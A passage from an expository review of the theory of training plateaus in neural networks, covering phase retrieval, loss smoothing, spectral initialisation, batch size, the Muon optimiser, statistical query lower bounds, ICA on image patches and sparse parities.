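Kovačević and colleagues studied a learner and a target that both use a truncated square, which equals z² until z² reaches a limit M and then levels off. This bounds the label, so a single example contributes at most a constant multiple of M/α. Once α exceeds a constant that depends on M, no single example can contribute as much as w* does. They proved that full-batch training on the sphere then reaches an overlap close to 1, and that the overlap gets closer to 1 as M and α grow. Online SGD on the same problem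 still needs on the order of d log d examples for any step size up to order 1/d.

The matrix A now depends on w, because the learner's truncation removes examples on which w·x is large. The proof shows that, for every w on the sphere, the two largest eigenvalues of A remain near 6 and 2, and its top eigenvector remains close to w*. Training can stop only at an eigenvector of the current matrix, and the loss has a downhill direction at every eigenvector except the top one, so a random start ends near w* or −w*.

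Full-batch training needs fewer examples because it can reuse the same ones for every doubling of the overlap, while online SGD needs on the order of d new examples each time. In full-batch training, w* is already the top direction of A, and each multiplication by A increases the component along w* a little more. The factor log d therefore appears in the number of steps instead of the number of examples.

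The argument on the sphere doesn't bound the number of steps, and it leaves a small final error at any fixed α. Kovačević and colleagues removed both limitations for the squared error by starting from extremely small weights, of length d⁻¹⁵. Their theorem uses on the order of d examples and a small constant step size. After a search phase of order log d steps, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the weights converge to exactly w* or −w*. Earlier guarantees for ordinary full-batch training, such as that of Chen and colleagues, required more examples by logarithmic factors.

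Early in training the weights are small, so the learner's output is negligible and the gradient of the squared error is almost exactly −Aw. Each step multiplies the component along w* by about 1 + 6η and the others by about 1 + 2η, so their ratio grows like e⁴ᵗ, where t is η times the number of steps. The ratio starts at 1/√d and reaches 1 at t = ln(d)/8, the same time as for the population loss. The component along w* takes until about t = 2.6 ln d to grow from d⁻¹⁵·⁵ to order 1. At d = 10,000 these times are 1.15 and 24, so the direction is right long before the loss falls. This is silent alignment again, and in this case the plateau comes mostly from the small starting length of w.

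These results cover only a single unit with exponent 2. It is not known whether long full-batch training saves more when the exponent is higher. Exact recovery for ordinary, untruncated phase retrieval with on the order of d examples is also an open problem, because the loss near the solution remains highly non-convex.

### Curvature that points the right way, then stops

With a few examples per dimension, the loss around a random start differs considerably from the population loss, because sampling error spreads the zero curvatures of the flat directions into a wide band of positive and negative values. The downhill direction towards w* is noticeable only if there are enough examples for its curvature to lie below the whole band.

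Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, calculated how many examples this takes. They used full-batch training on the sphere with very small steps, and a loss that divides the squared error on each example by a + y, with a = 1. Like truncation, this limits the influence of rare large labels. In the limit of large d, when α exceeds 1.13, the lowest curvature at a random start separates from the band and its direction has a non-zero overlap with w*.

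Training can still fail when α is above 1.13. As the weights move downhill, the lowest-curvature direction turns away from w*. If α is below about 6.55, this direction eventually loses all overlap with w* (by a time of about 3 at α = 5.05), and the weights settle in poor local minima near the equator, where the lowest curvature is almost zero. If α is above 6.55, these points are saddles with a way down towards w*, and training finds it.

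At finite d, however, training can use the early curvature before it disappears. The overlap grows exponentially at first. At d = 2048, it starts at about 0.022, so it needs to grow only 45-fold. If d is infinite, the overlap starts at zero, and no finite time is enough.

Experiments with d between 512 and 2048 agree with this. Runs from random starts recovered w* at values of α well below the predicted threshold of 6.55, and one run with d = 2048 succeeded at α = 3.1. To imitate a very large d, Bonnaire and colleagues first trained for 60,000 steps while forcing the overlap to stay at zero, and then lifted the constraint. These runs succeeded only when α was about 5.5 or higher, and the results differed little between the three values of d. The researchers do not explain the remaining gap to 6.55, but suggest that it may be another effect of finite d.

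Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, counted the local minima that obstruct gradient descent. Their main calculations use the same loss with a = 0.01, a value that lowers the thresholds. The highest-loss minima on the equator become unstable towards w* at α = 2.76, and the lowest-loss ones at α = 4.39. A cruder count, made without checking for a single downhill direction, rules out minima on the equator only above α = 7.5.

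In simulations with d = 512 and the same forced start, training began to succeed close to the value of α at which the most common minima become unstable. That value is near 4, so some minima with a lower loss still exist, but training seldom ends up in them. Training can therefore succeed even when the landscape has bad minima.

At these minima, the unit's projections w·x closely match the true projections in size on the training examples, although w has zero overlap with w*. With so few examples per dimension, the weights can fit many labels by moving along directions that are flat in the population loss.

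The calculations give the average number of minima, which a few unusual training sets could dominate, and they use methods from physics that mathematicians haven't yet made fully rigorous. They also agree less well with simulations for runs that start with some overlap. Training behaves as the infinite-d theory predicts only if the overlap is still small when the curvature towards w* disappears, so d has to grow exponentially with the time at which this happens. Simulations at ordinary sizes can therefore make phase retrieval look easier than it is at very large d.

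## Which other changes to training shorten the stall?

Near the equator, each example's gradient contains a weak pull towards w* and a much larger error. Some changes to training reduce the number of examples needed by strengthening the pull relative to the error. Others only allow larger steps, so training takes fewer steps. Nearly all of these changes require knowing something in advance, such as the target function or its information exponent k.

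### Smoothing the loss

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, cut the examples needed for k of 3 or more from about dᵏ⁻¹ to about dᵏᐟ² by changing the loss that online SGD follows. Their argument starts from a single step. On average, a step of size η changes the overlap by

ηS − ½η²Nm,

where S is the average pull towards w* and N is the average squared length of a single-example gradient. The second term is the shrinkage from rescaling the weights. The change is largest at η = S/(Nm), and m² then grows by S²/N per example. This signal-to-noise ratio determines how many examples the search phase takes.

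Without smoothing, S is about mᵏ⁻¹ and N is about d. At a random start, where m² = 1/d, the ratio is about d⁻ᵏ, so doubling m² takes about dᵏ⁻¹ examples.

Smoothing replaces the loss at w with its average over all unit vectors at a fixed angle from w. The theorem allows λ, the tangent of that angle, to be as large as d¹ᐟ⁴, which is 10 at d = 10,000. The angle is then 84°, so the average is over weight vectors almost perpendicular to w.

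Take k = 3 and the loss 1 − m³. A perturbed weight vector has overlap (m + λu)/√(1 + λ²), where u is the overlap of the random perturbation with w*. The average of u is zero and the average of u² is about 1/d, so the average of the cubed overlap is approximately

(m³ + 3mλ²/d) / (1 + λ²)³ᐟ².

The new term is linear in m, so the smoothed loss has a slope at the equator. Smoothing creates a linear term for every odd k and a quadratic term for every even k.

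At d = 10,000 and λ = 10, smoothing weakens the pull at a random start from 0.0003 to 0.00003, but it shrinks the error far more. For a typical input, perturbing w adds nearly Gaussian noise to w·x, and averaging over that noise multiplies the third Hermite polynomial by about λ⁻³. The single-example gradient is therefore about 1,000 times shorter, and S²/N rises by a factor of λ⁴ = 10,000.

The gain lasts until the overlap reaches λ/√d, or 0.1 here. Reaching that overlap takes on the order of 10⁶ examples, and the rest of the search takes about the same number. For general k and λ, the total number of examples is about dᵏ⁻¹/λ²ᵏ⁻⁴.

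| k | Examples without smoothing, d = 10,000 | Examples with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ |

The formula gives no gain from smoothing when k = 2, as in phase retrieval. Raising λ above d¹ᐟ⁴ gives no further gain, because the pull and the error then shrink together.

Damian and colleagues tested the prediction for k = 3, 4 and 5, with d from 256 to 8,192 and ten random seeds. The number of examples needed to reach m² = ½ grew roughly like dᵏᐟ² for each k. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a known target function and a starting overlap that is positive and at least of order 1/√d. The step size also depends on k. Smoothing uses no extra examples, because the learner can average the loss on one example over many weight vectors.

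### Starting from a computed direction

Gradient descent can also start from a rough estimate of w* computed from the data. In phase retrieval, the standard method is spectral initialisation, which uses the top eigenvector of the previous section's matrix A as the starting direction. With plenty of data, A has an eigenvalue close to 6 along w* and eigenvalues close to 2 in the other directions, so each multiplication by A roughly triples the ratio of a vector's component along w* to the rest. At d = 1,000,000, seven multiplications raise a random vector's overlap with w* from about 0.001 to about 0.91, where the loss is steep, so gradient descent begins in the descent phase.

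Each multiplication uses the whole training set, so it takes about as much computation as one full-batch gradient step. Spectral initialisation does the search with linear algebra, but the number of multiplications still grows like log d. Full-batch gradient descent from tiny weights performs nearly the same computation, so spectral initialisation saves the same factor of log d in examples, again only if the learner limits the influence of very large labels.

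Spectral initialisation works without the exact target function, as long as the labels tend to be larger when the projection onto w* is large in either direction. If the labels tend to be smaller, the bottom eigenvector replaces the top one.

For k = 3, A carries no information about w*, but the lengths of the inputs do. If y = z³ − 3z, the average of yx is zero, yet the average of

y (|x|² − d − 2) x

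is exactly 6w*. Inputs with a large projection z are slightly longer than average, so weighting by length favours the examples whose labels reveal the sign of z. This is also where the linear term in the smoothed loss comes from. As λ goes to infinity, the smoothed gradient stops depending on w and becomes this kind of average, which Damian and colleagues trace to the partial trace algorithm for tensors.

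The estimate is noisy, with an error of length about d√(12/n) after n examples. At d = 10,000, a million examples give an overlap of about 0.17, compared with about 0.01 for a random start. Getting close to w* with this estimate alone takes on the order of d² examples, or 10⁸ at this d. But the learner can stop at d³ᐟ² examples and start ordinary gradient descent from the estimate, which brings the total down to about d³ᐟ², as with smoothing.

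For even k, the same method uses about dᵏᐟ² examples to produce a matrix whose top eigenvector estimates w*. The learner must know the input distribution precisely, because a small unmodelled variation in the inputs' length could swamp the correlation that the method measures.

### Larger batches

Averaging the gradient over a batch of B fresh examples reduces N from d to about d/B, so the best step size is B times larger. Training then takes B times fewer steps but uses the same number of examples. In *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) worked out how large B can get before this proportional saving in steps ends.

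At a random start, the best step size η is about B d⁻ᵏᐟ², so it reaches 1 when B is about dᵏᐟ². With the squared error, η can't usefully grow beyond 1, because part of the gradient comes from the unit's own output, points along w, and doesn't shrink with d. When η is well above 1, this part changes w by more than the length of w at every step, and the overlap behaves unpredictably.

The correlation loss largely lacks this self-interaction. With this loss, larger batches continue to reduce the number of steps until B is about dᵏ⁻¹. For k = 3 and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, the counts are as follows.

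| Batch size | Steps, squared error | Examples, squared error | Steps, correlation loss | Examples, correlation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 2 | 10,000 |

A single step is enough if the batch contains about dᵏ examples, which is a million here. The batch must be this large because one step has to produce a good direction by itself. The pull has size d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² and the error across all d directions has length √(d/B), so the two are equal at B = dᵏ. When training takes many small steps, their errors largely cancel, so each gradient can be much less accurate.

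Larger batches also shorten the stall in phase retrieval. At d = 10,000, going from single examples to batches of 10,000 reduces the number of steps from about 90,000 to about 9. Learning in one step would take on the order of d² = 10⁸ examples.

Arnaboldi and colleagues compared the two losses in simulations with k = 3. With large batches, the correlation loss left the plateau sooner but then levelled off at a higher error, because its minimum isn't the correct solution. They therefore suggest starting with the correlation loss and switching to the squared error after the escape. Their theorems cover one unit and one hidden direction, and require a starting overlap of order 1/√d with the right sign, a step size that again depends on k, and a fresh batch at every step. Reusing a batch changes the counts, as the previous section showed. Apart from the single-step case, the theorems don't cover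 batches larger than about dᵏ⁻¹.

### Choosing the inputs

In all these settings, the inputs arrive at random. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) instead studies a learner that chooses each input and then observes its label, as a robot does when it tries an action and receives a reward. The inputs have length 1 instead of about √d, and the label is g(w*·x) plus noise whose size doesn't depend on d.

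The learner's choice is

x = √(1 − σ²) w + σZ,

where Z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w and σ sets how far the learner explores. It then takes an ordinary SGD step on that example. For g(z) = z^q with an odd q of at least 3, this takes about d^q examples, up to logarithms. Any method that fixes its inputs in advance needs at least about d^(q + 1). At d = 100 and q = 3, that is 10⁶ examples instead of 10⁸.

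The first doubling of the overlap takes about d^q examples whether the inputs are random or chosen by the interactive learner. At d = 100, a typical input's projection onto w* is 0.1, so the label, which is the cube of the projection, is about 0.001, and the noise is around a thousand times larger. With random inputs, the labels stay around 0.001 however much the learner has found out, and each later doubling takes four times as many examples as the one before. The interactive learner picks inputs close to w, so its labels grow with the overlap, reaching about 0.22 at an overlap of m = 0.7 with σ = 0.5, and later doublings take fewer examples.

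This stall has a different cause from the one in phase retrieval. The signal is weak because short inputs have tiny projections onto w*, and z³ is almost flat near zero. With Gaussian inputs of length √d, z³ has information exponent 1 and there is no search phase.

The theorem requires g to be known, increasing, and steep near z = 1. In addition, g must either have a slope bounded away from zero or be convex for positive z. Rajaraman and Han note that the result can be extended to even functions that increase with |z|. The starting overlap must be at least 1/√d, and the learner can check this with about d^q extra examples.

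If g isn't increasing, the method can fail completely. For inputs near w, the loss is approximately the squared difference between g(√(1 − σ²)) and g(√(1 − σ²) m), which falls steadily as m grows only if g rises steadily. Rajaraman and Han construct a function that first decreases and then increases, and prove that if a run explores little and starts with an overlap of at most 0.1, its overlap almost certainly stays below 0.2.

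### Changing the update rule

*Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Vicente and Caticha, 1997) derived the online learning update that reduces the average error most per example. Vicente and Caticha applied it to soft committee machines, whose plateau occurs when all the units have learned the same feature. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and two learner units, the plateau was far shorter than with ordinary gradient descent, and in some cases it vanished.

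When the target had only one unit, the optimised rule switched off the learner's spare unit after about one example per dimension. When the target had two, the rule lengthened the two weight vectors and pushed them in opposite directions, which amplified their small differences. But computing the rule requires the distribution of the inputs and the learner's current overlaps with the target, which aren't available to a learner. Vicente and Caticha suggested estimating them during training.

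Muon is an optimiser that companies now use to train large language models. Before each step, it orthogonalises the gradient of each weight matrix, meaning that it sets all the gradient's singular values to 1. The full method also averages gradients over time and uses a fast approximation instead of an exact decomposition.

In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) examined a two-layer linear network, which fits a target matrix with a product of two weight matrices. Under gradient descent from small weights, the network learns the target's pairs of input and output directions one at a time, with a saddle between one pair and the next. Under Muon, once the weight matrices have aligned with the target, every pair grows by the same amount η per step.

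In the earlier example, the strengths are 2 and 1 and the weights start at 10⁻⁴. Gradient descent learns the stronger pair at time 4.6 and the weaker one at 9.2. Under Muon, each weight grows at speed 1 until it reaches the square root of its pair's strength, so the weaker pair finishes first, at time 1, and the stronger one at 1.41. Starting at 10⁻⁸ would double the gradient descent times and leave Muon's almost unchanged.

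With a constant step size, Muon's steps don't shrink near the solution, so the step size has to decay for Muon to settle. Muon can also bounce back and forth across zero if the starting weights are badly misaligned and the steps are too large. Rhee and colleagues derive these results by calculation and simulation, without rigorous proof, and they leave out gradient averaging.

*Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence theorem for the similar problem of fitting a symmetric target matrix as UUᵀ. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the ratio of the target's largest non-zero eigenvalue to its smallest, while simplified Muon needs a number that depends only on the desired accuracy. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and U has at least as many columns as rows, 32 steps of simplified Muon give an error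 of at most 10⁻⁶, whatever the size of the matrix. The theorem requires an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, a step size that shrinks geometrically, and starting weights whose columns or rows are perpendicular and equal in length. If U has fewer columns than rows, the starting weights must also be small enough, and the guarantee holds with probability 0.99.

The dependence on dimension disappears here because the learner has the exact target matrix. Suppose the target is w*w*ᵀ and U is a single tiny vector u. The gradient is then almost exactly −(w*·u)w*, which points along w* however small the overlap w*·u is. Muon rescales the gradient to length 1 and reaches the right direction in one step, whereas gradient descent takes time of about ln(√d/|u|).

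Orthogonalising the gradient doesn't shorten the stall in phase retrieval from single examples. The model is a single unit with a weight vector instead of a matrix, so its gradient is also a vector. Orthogonalising a vector only rescales it to length 1, which doesn't make the pull a larger share of the gradient.

Long, Gu and Xie (2026) make the broadest claim about Muon and saddles in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*. They consider a saddle whose downhill curvature is −c and a weight matrix whose gradient is a low-rank signal plus noise. They prove that Muon first needs a time of order 1/(ηc), multiplied by a logarithm of the noise level relative to c, for the signal to stand out, and then leaves the saddle's neighbourhood in a few steps. For AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each weight separately, they prove an escape time of at least order √D, where D is the number of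 weights in the matrix. Their introduction gives the stronger figure D/c².

In their simulations, with matrix sizes from 256 to 8,192, Muon's escape time stayed constant or fell as the size increased, while AdamW's grew roughly in proportion to the size wherever the curvature was not too small. In a separate test, they confined the starting weights to two directions and trained the model to fit a full matrix. The weights spread into many directions within 20 steps under Muon, but slowly under AdamW.

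Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to the stall at a random start. First, the norm of the noise matrix stays bounded as the dimension grows, so the noise in each weight has to shrink. In phase retrieval, the error in a single-example gradient instead grows like √d. The theorem's version of Muon also multiplies each update by a factor that grows with the matrix size, so its steps get longer in larger networks. Second, the bound requires negative curvature and becomes infinite as c goes to zero, so it doesn't cover the degenerate saddles of targets with k of 3 or more. Long and colleagues point out that their signal-to-noise measure could worsen as networks grow, which would bring back the dependence on size.

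### How much further could training go?

Lower bounds show how many examples a whole class of methods needs. The usual tool is the statistical query model, in which the learner asks for the average of some function of the input and label, without seeing individual examples, and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. In the correlational version, the learner can only ask for the average of the label times a function of the input. Gradient descent on fresh data with the squared error or the correlation loss fits this version, because the label appears in its gradients only multiplied by a function of the input.

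Damian and colleagues prove that a correlational learner needs a tolerance of about d⁻ᵏᐟ⁴ or smaller, up to logarithms, unless it makes exponentially many queries. Random candidates for w* have pairwise overlaps of about 1/√d, so their labels have correlations of only about d⁻ᵏᐟ². Any single query therefore has a correlation of at most about the square root of that, d⁻ᵏᐟ⁴, with most candidates. If the tolerance is larger than this, an answer of zero is within the tolerance for nearly all candidates, and the learner rules out very few.

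Averaging n examples gives an error of about 1/√n. This error equals the tolerance when n ≈ dᵏᐟ², which is the number of examples that smoothing needs. These are the main counts for z³ − 3z at d = 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Class of method | Examples it needs at least | Examples a known method uses |
|---|---|---|
| Online SGD with small steps | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Correlational queries | 10⁶ | 10⁶, with a smoothed loss |
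| Any method | 10⁴ | 10⁴, with each example used twice |

General statistical queries can also transform the label, so the generative exponent predicts how many samples they need better than k does. This is why using each example twice gets below the correlational bound.

Translating tolerance into a number of examples is only a rule of thumb, since in the model the error in each answer can be as unhelpful as possible, while real sampling error is random. Barzilai and Shamir collect cases where the translation goes wrong. In one, each example is a d × d matrix of Gaussian noise plus a hidden term vvᵀ, and the task is to find v. The query bound translates to about d² examples, but order d is enough. Gradient methods start near a saddle, where the gradient is so small that an adversarial error could cancel it completely, but real noise doesn't.

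In another case, each input is a string of d random signs and the label is the sign at one fixed position. About log d examples are enough to identify the position, and SGD on a suitable sparse network can do it with that many. Yet Barzilai and Shamir prove that a learner with tolerance τ may need ½τ²d queries, which is 5,000 for τ = 0.1 and d = 1,000,000.

Their own lower bound for ordinary SGD, about dᵏ⁻¹ steps on the correlation loss, follows the real noise instead of using queries. Besides networks with one hidden layer, it covers deep networks whose first layer is linear and has width much smaller than d. For deep networks, however, the theorem assumes that rare, very large gradients don't dominate the average gradient, and nobody has shown when this holds. The assumption fails for a specially built network that learns parities with SGD, because some of its gradients vanish during training.

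The bound doesn't contradict the results on smoothing, because smoothing changes the loss. Barzilai and Shamir prove the bound for one example per step and expect larger batches to need the same total number of examples, which agrees with the batch-size results.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjectured that unmodified full-batch gradient descent succeeds with about dᵏᐟ² examples. Damian and colleagues expect the same of unmodified SGD with small batches drawn from a fixed training set, because over short periods its noise makes the weights jitter around a point, so on average they follow a smoothed gradient. If Damian and colleagues are right, a well-chosen ratio of step size to batch size could provide the smoothing without computing it explicitly. Neither conjecture has been proved, but the lower bounds for fresh examples don't rule them out, since both involve reusing data.

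## Do real data and large networks show the same stall?

Most of the calculations so far assume Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction, and a network with one hidden layer or a single unit. Real data aren't Gaussian and vary more in some directions than in others, and large networks learn many things at once. Their loss curves do go flat, but a plateau can have many causes. Measuring how the plateau's length changes with the size of the inputs, and how the weights change while the loss is flat, helps to identify the cause.

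### A few strong input directions

Images and text embeddings have a few directions with large variance and many with very little. Braun and colleagues model this with a version of phase retrieval in which the variance λᵢ of the i-th input direction is proportional to i⁻ᵃ, with a above 1, and the variances sum to 1. Gradient descent escapes low overlap quickly in this model because of where training starts.

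The population loss depends on the variance of w·x and on its correlation with w*·x. If all the input variances are equal, this correlation is the overlap m. Otherwise the strong directions count for more, and the correlation at a random start is typically about 1/√D, where

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

D is an effective number of input directions. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction carries all the variance. These values are for d = 1,000,000.

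| Exponent a | Effective number of directions D | Typical correlation at a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 280,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 126 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

When a is above 1, D approaches a fixed value as d grows. The saddles still exist at every w for which w·x is uncorrelated with w*·x and has a third of the variance of w*·x, but a random start is no longer close to them in a way that affects the loss.

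Braun and colleagues nevertheless prove an escape time of order log d. In their setup, w starts with length 1 while w* has length about √d, so the variance of w·x starts about d times too small. Most of the log d is therefore the time the small weights need to grow, and this delay would occur even if w started in the right direction.

In simulations with a fixed step size, the escape was faster when a was larger, but some of that gain comes from the choice of units. Braun and colleagues prove that the correlation term grows at a rate above 4λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest variance, and their equation for the rate implies that it is at most 12λ₁. The rate equals 12λ₁ when all the variances are equal. So if we choose the step size to suit λ₁, growth is no faster with unequal variances, and the advantage comes from the better start.

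Late in training, the error in the i-th weight shrinks at a rate of 8λᵢ, so weak directions take longer to learn. With a = 2 and d = 1000, the weakest direction takes a million times as long as the strongest. The number of directions learned by time τ is proportional to τ^(1/a). The mean squared error of the weights stays close to its starting value until long after the escape, then falls as training reaches the weaker directions. These directions, not a saddle, cause the long plateau in the weight error. The directions not yet learned barely affect the loss because they contribute little to the output.

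The theory covers gradient descent on the population loss with very small steps. It says nothing about how many examples online SGD would need.

### What happens when the strong directions are removed

Some methods whiten the inputs before learning starts, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1. This removes the differences in variance, and the good start with them. Independent component analysis (ICA) whitens the data and then looks for projections w·x whose distribution is as far from Gaussian as possible. On patches of photographs, ICA finds small striped edge detectors that look much like the first-layer filters of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Because of this similarity, *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) uses ICA as a model of how networks learn features.

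Their synthetic inputs are Gaussian in all directions except one, v. Along v, the data form two equally common clusters. Without whitening, this is the two-cluster problem of Ben Arous and colleagues, which has information exponent 2 because the variance is largest along v. Whitening makes the variance along v the same as everywhere else, and the symmetry between the clusters removes any signal in the mean and the third moment. The first trace of v is then in the fourth moment. For a unit vector w with overlap m = w·v,

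average of (w·x)⁴ = 3 + κm⁴,

where κ is negative and depends on how far apart the clusters are. So whitening raises the information exponent from 2 to 4.

The most popular ICA algorithm is FastICA. If it measures non-Gaussianity by the fourth power, it replaces w at each step with the average of

4(w·x)³x − 12(w·x)²w

and rescales the result to length 1. For these data, the average of 4(w·x)³x is 12w + 4κm³v, and the average of 12(w·x)²w is 12w. The two large terms cancel and leave 4κm³v. With unlimited data, FastICA therefore finds v in a single step from almost any start. Ricci and colleagues prove the same for the functions that practitioners use, and show that the step achieves almost nothing without the subtracted term.

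With limited data, the cancellation isn't exact. At a random start, the useful vector 4κm³v has length of order d⁻³ᐟ², while averaging over n examples leaves an error of order √(d/n). The useful vector is longer than the error only if n exceeds about d⁴. The same threshold on n applies to a single large gradient step at k = 4.

In FastICA experiments with d² examples per step, the overlap with v stayed at about 1/√d. With d³·² examples it grew slowly and fluctuated a lot, and with d⁴ FastICA found v within a few steps. It made no difference whether each step used new data or reused the same data. The next table compares the methods at d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

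| Method | Examples needed | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with unlimited computing time | d | 100 |
| Online SGD on a smoothed loss | d² | 10,000 |
| Online SGD | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| FastICA | d⁴ | 100,000,000 |

Theoretical evidence suggests that no efficient algorithm can succeed with fewer than about d² examples. Smoothing succeeds with about that many only if the function that measures non-Gaussianity has no quadratic part. The usual functions have a quadratic part, which after whitening adds noise to the gradient but no signal, so smoothing doesn't help. The fourth Hermite polynomial works, but choosing it requires knowing that the signal is in the fourth moment.

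### Photographs

Ricci and colleagues then ran FastICA on random patches from ImageNet. With 2d patches, the test loss stayed near its starting value, as in a search phase. With 2d² patches, the loss fell from the first steps, although the theory for synthetic data predicts that about d⁴ are needed.

They tested two possible reasons for this. First, image patches have a nonzero third moment, which would lower the information exponent to 3. But FastICA's functions are symmetric and can't detect it, and FastICA found nothing in synthetic data with only a third-moment signal. Second, projections of images have heavier tails than those of two clusters. On heavy-tailed synthetic data, FastICA still followed the d⁴ law, but with larger fluctuations, which may help at moderate d.

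Ricci and colleagues conclude that images are much more strongly non-Gaussian than their synthetic data. Along the edge detectors, the fourth moment was more than twice as large as along random directions, whereas in their heavy-tailed synthetic data the ratio is exactly 2. By the argument above, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of κ, so a κ ten times as large would reduce it by a factor of 100. That could explain success at one patch size, but the number needed would still grow with the same power of d. We can't determine that power for images from two sample sizes. The test does show that FastICA has a search phase on real data, which ends much earlier than the synthetic model predicts.

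The evidence from image networks is less direct. Ricci and colleagues tracked the excess kurtosis of the first-layer projections in three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For data with variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3, which is zero for Gaussian data. It was close to zero early in training, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and levelled off. The striped filters appeared during the rise. A unit escaping mediocrity would behave this way, but so would a unit held back for other reasons, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because Ricci and colleagues didn't vary the input size.

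Images also contain many non-Gaussian directions, whereas the synthetic data hide only one. Brito analyses a unit whose inputs mix K independent non-Gaussian features. With one feature per input coordinate, the loss on the sphere has 2d minima, 2ᵈ maxima and

3ᵈ − 2ᵈ − 2d − 1

saddles. That makes 12 saddles for d = 3 and 58,004 for d = 10. At each of them, some of the weights have equal size and the rest are zero.

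The learning time doesn't depend on the number of saddles, though. Near a random start, only the overlap with the closest feature matters, and it is about as large as the largest overlap that K random units would have with a single target. If the features have asymmetric distributions, the loss is cubic in the overlap and the learning time is proportional to d²/log K. For symmetric features, it is proportional to d³/(log K)². These are the thresholds for k = 3 and k = 4, reduced because the unit can start near any of K targets. Going from 10 features to 1,000 shortens the learning time for asymmetric features by only a factor of 3. Brito simulated the asymmetric case with K = d, and the learning time followed the predicted curve.

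Brito suggests that the d² law could help explain why convolutional networks work so well. A filter that reads a 10 × 10 pixel patch has 100 inputs, while a unit that reads a whole 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000, so under this law the filter learns about 10,000 times faster. Nobody has tested the idea on trained convolutional networks.

A deep network also has to combine what its filters find, and this can bring the search phase back. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* studies a convolution-like network with L layers, in which each unit reads d values from the layer below, so the input has dᴸ numbers. Each layer's function has information exponent 1, so a single layer would have no search phase. With several layers, the pull on each layer is proportional to the product of the other layers' overlaps, which is about d⁻⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² at a random start. The paper, which also assumes Gaussian inputs,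 proves that online SGD from a favourable start recovers every layer's direction with about dᴸ⁻¹ examples. With three layers and d = 100, that is 10,000 examples for an input of a million numbers. Small filters still help a great deal, but the escape takes longer with more layers.

### Parities and hidden progress

In 2022, sparse parities became a standard example of a network that seems to learn nothing and then suddenly succeeds. The input is a string of d random signs, and the label is the product of k of them, at positions the learner doesn't know. With d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and if even one position in a guessed triple is wrong, the product of its signs has no correlation with the label.

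Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of networks on this task, including networks with one hidden layer, single units with an oscillating activation function, and small transformers. They used d up to 30 and k from 2 to 4. For most of the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of d, with a larger exponent for larger k.

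The experiments rule out the idea that SGD wanders at random until it finds the right positions. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so some of the million runs should have finished unusually early, but none did. Training time varied with the starting weights but changed little when only the data changed. Widening the network soon stopped helping, whereas it would speed up a random search in proportion to the width.

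The first gradient shows what happens instead. For one ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, trained with the correlation loss, the gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of y xᵢ over all inputs, with inputs whose sum is negative counted as zero. If position i is relevant, y xᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 relevant signs. Otherwise, it is the product of k + 1 signs. Both products are correlated with whether the sum is positive, but the longer one much more weakly. For d = 101, the known formulas for the majority function give these values.

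| k | Gradient at a relevant position | Gradient at another position | Examples until the sampling error is as small as the relevant gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 3 million |

With k relevant signs, the relevant gradient has size d⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ², so finding their positions takes about dᵏ⁻¹ examples. This is also the threshold for online SGD on a single-index model with information exponent k. The number of relevant signs plays the role of the information exponent, and the vector of ones has the same small overlap with each coordinate as a random vector.

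SGD then amplifies this small difference. Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training. On parities, this change grew steadily during the plateau, although the growth was not visible in the loss. Training on random labels did not produce the same pattern.

They also analysed a simpler network that can be solved exactly. It divides the inputs into k equal blocks, each containing one relevant position, and multiplies together one weighted sum from each block. If all the weights start at 1, only the k relevant weights have a population gradient, and each of them follows

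da/dt = aᵏ⁻¹.

For k of 3 or more, this is the overlap equation for small overlaps, up to a constant. The solution becomes infinite at time 1/(k − 2). The output is no better than a guess until a reaches about √(d/k), because until then the other weights in the block have a larger combined effect. At that point, only a fraction of order (d/k)⁻⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ᐟ² of the time is left. With blocks of 100 inputs, that is roughly a tenth for k = 3 and a hundredth for k = 4. Before then, the network's error is 49% or more, as Barak and colleagues prove for this case.

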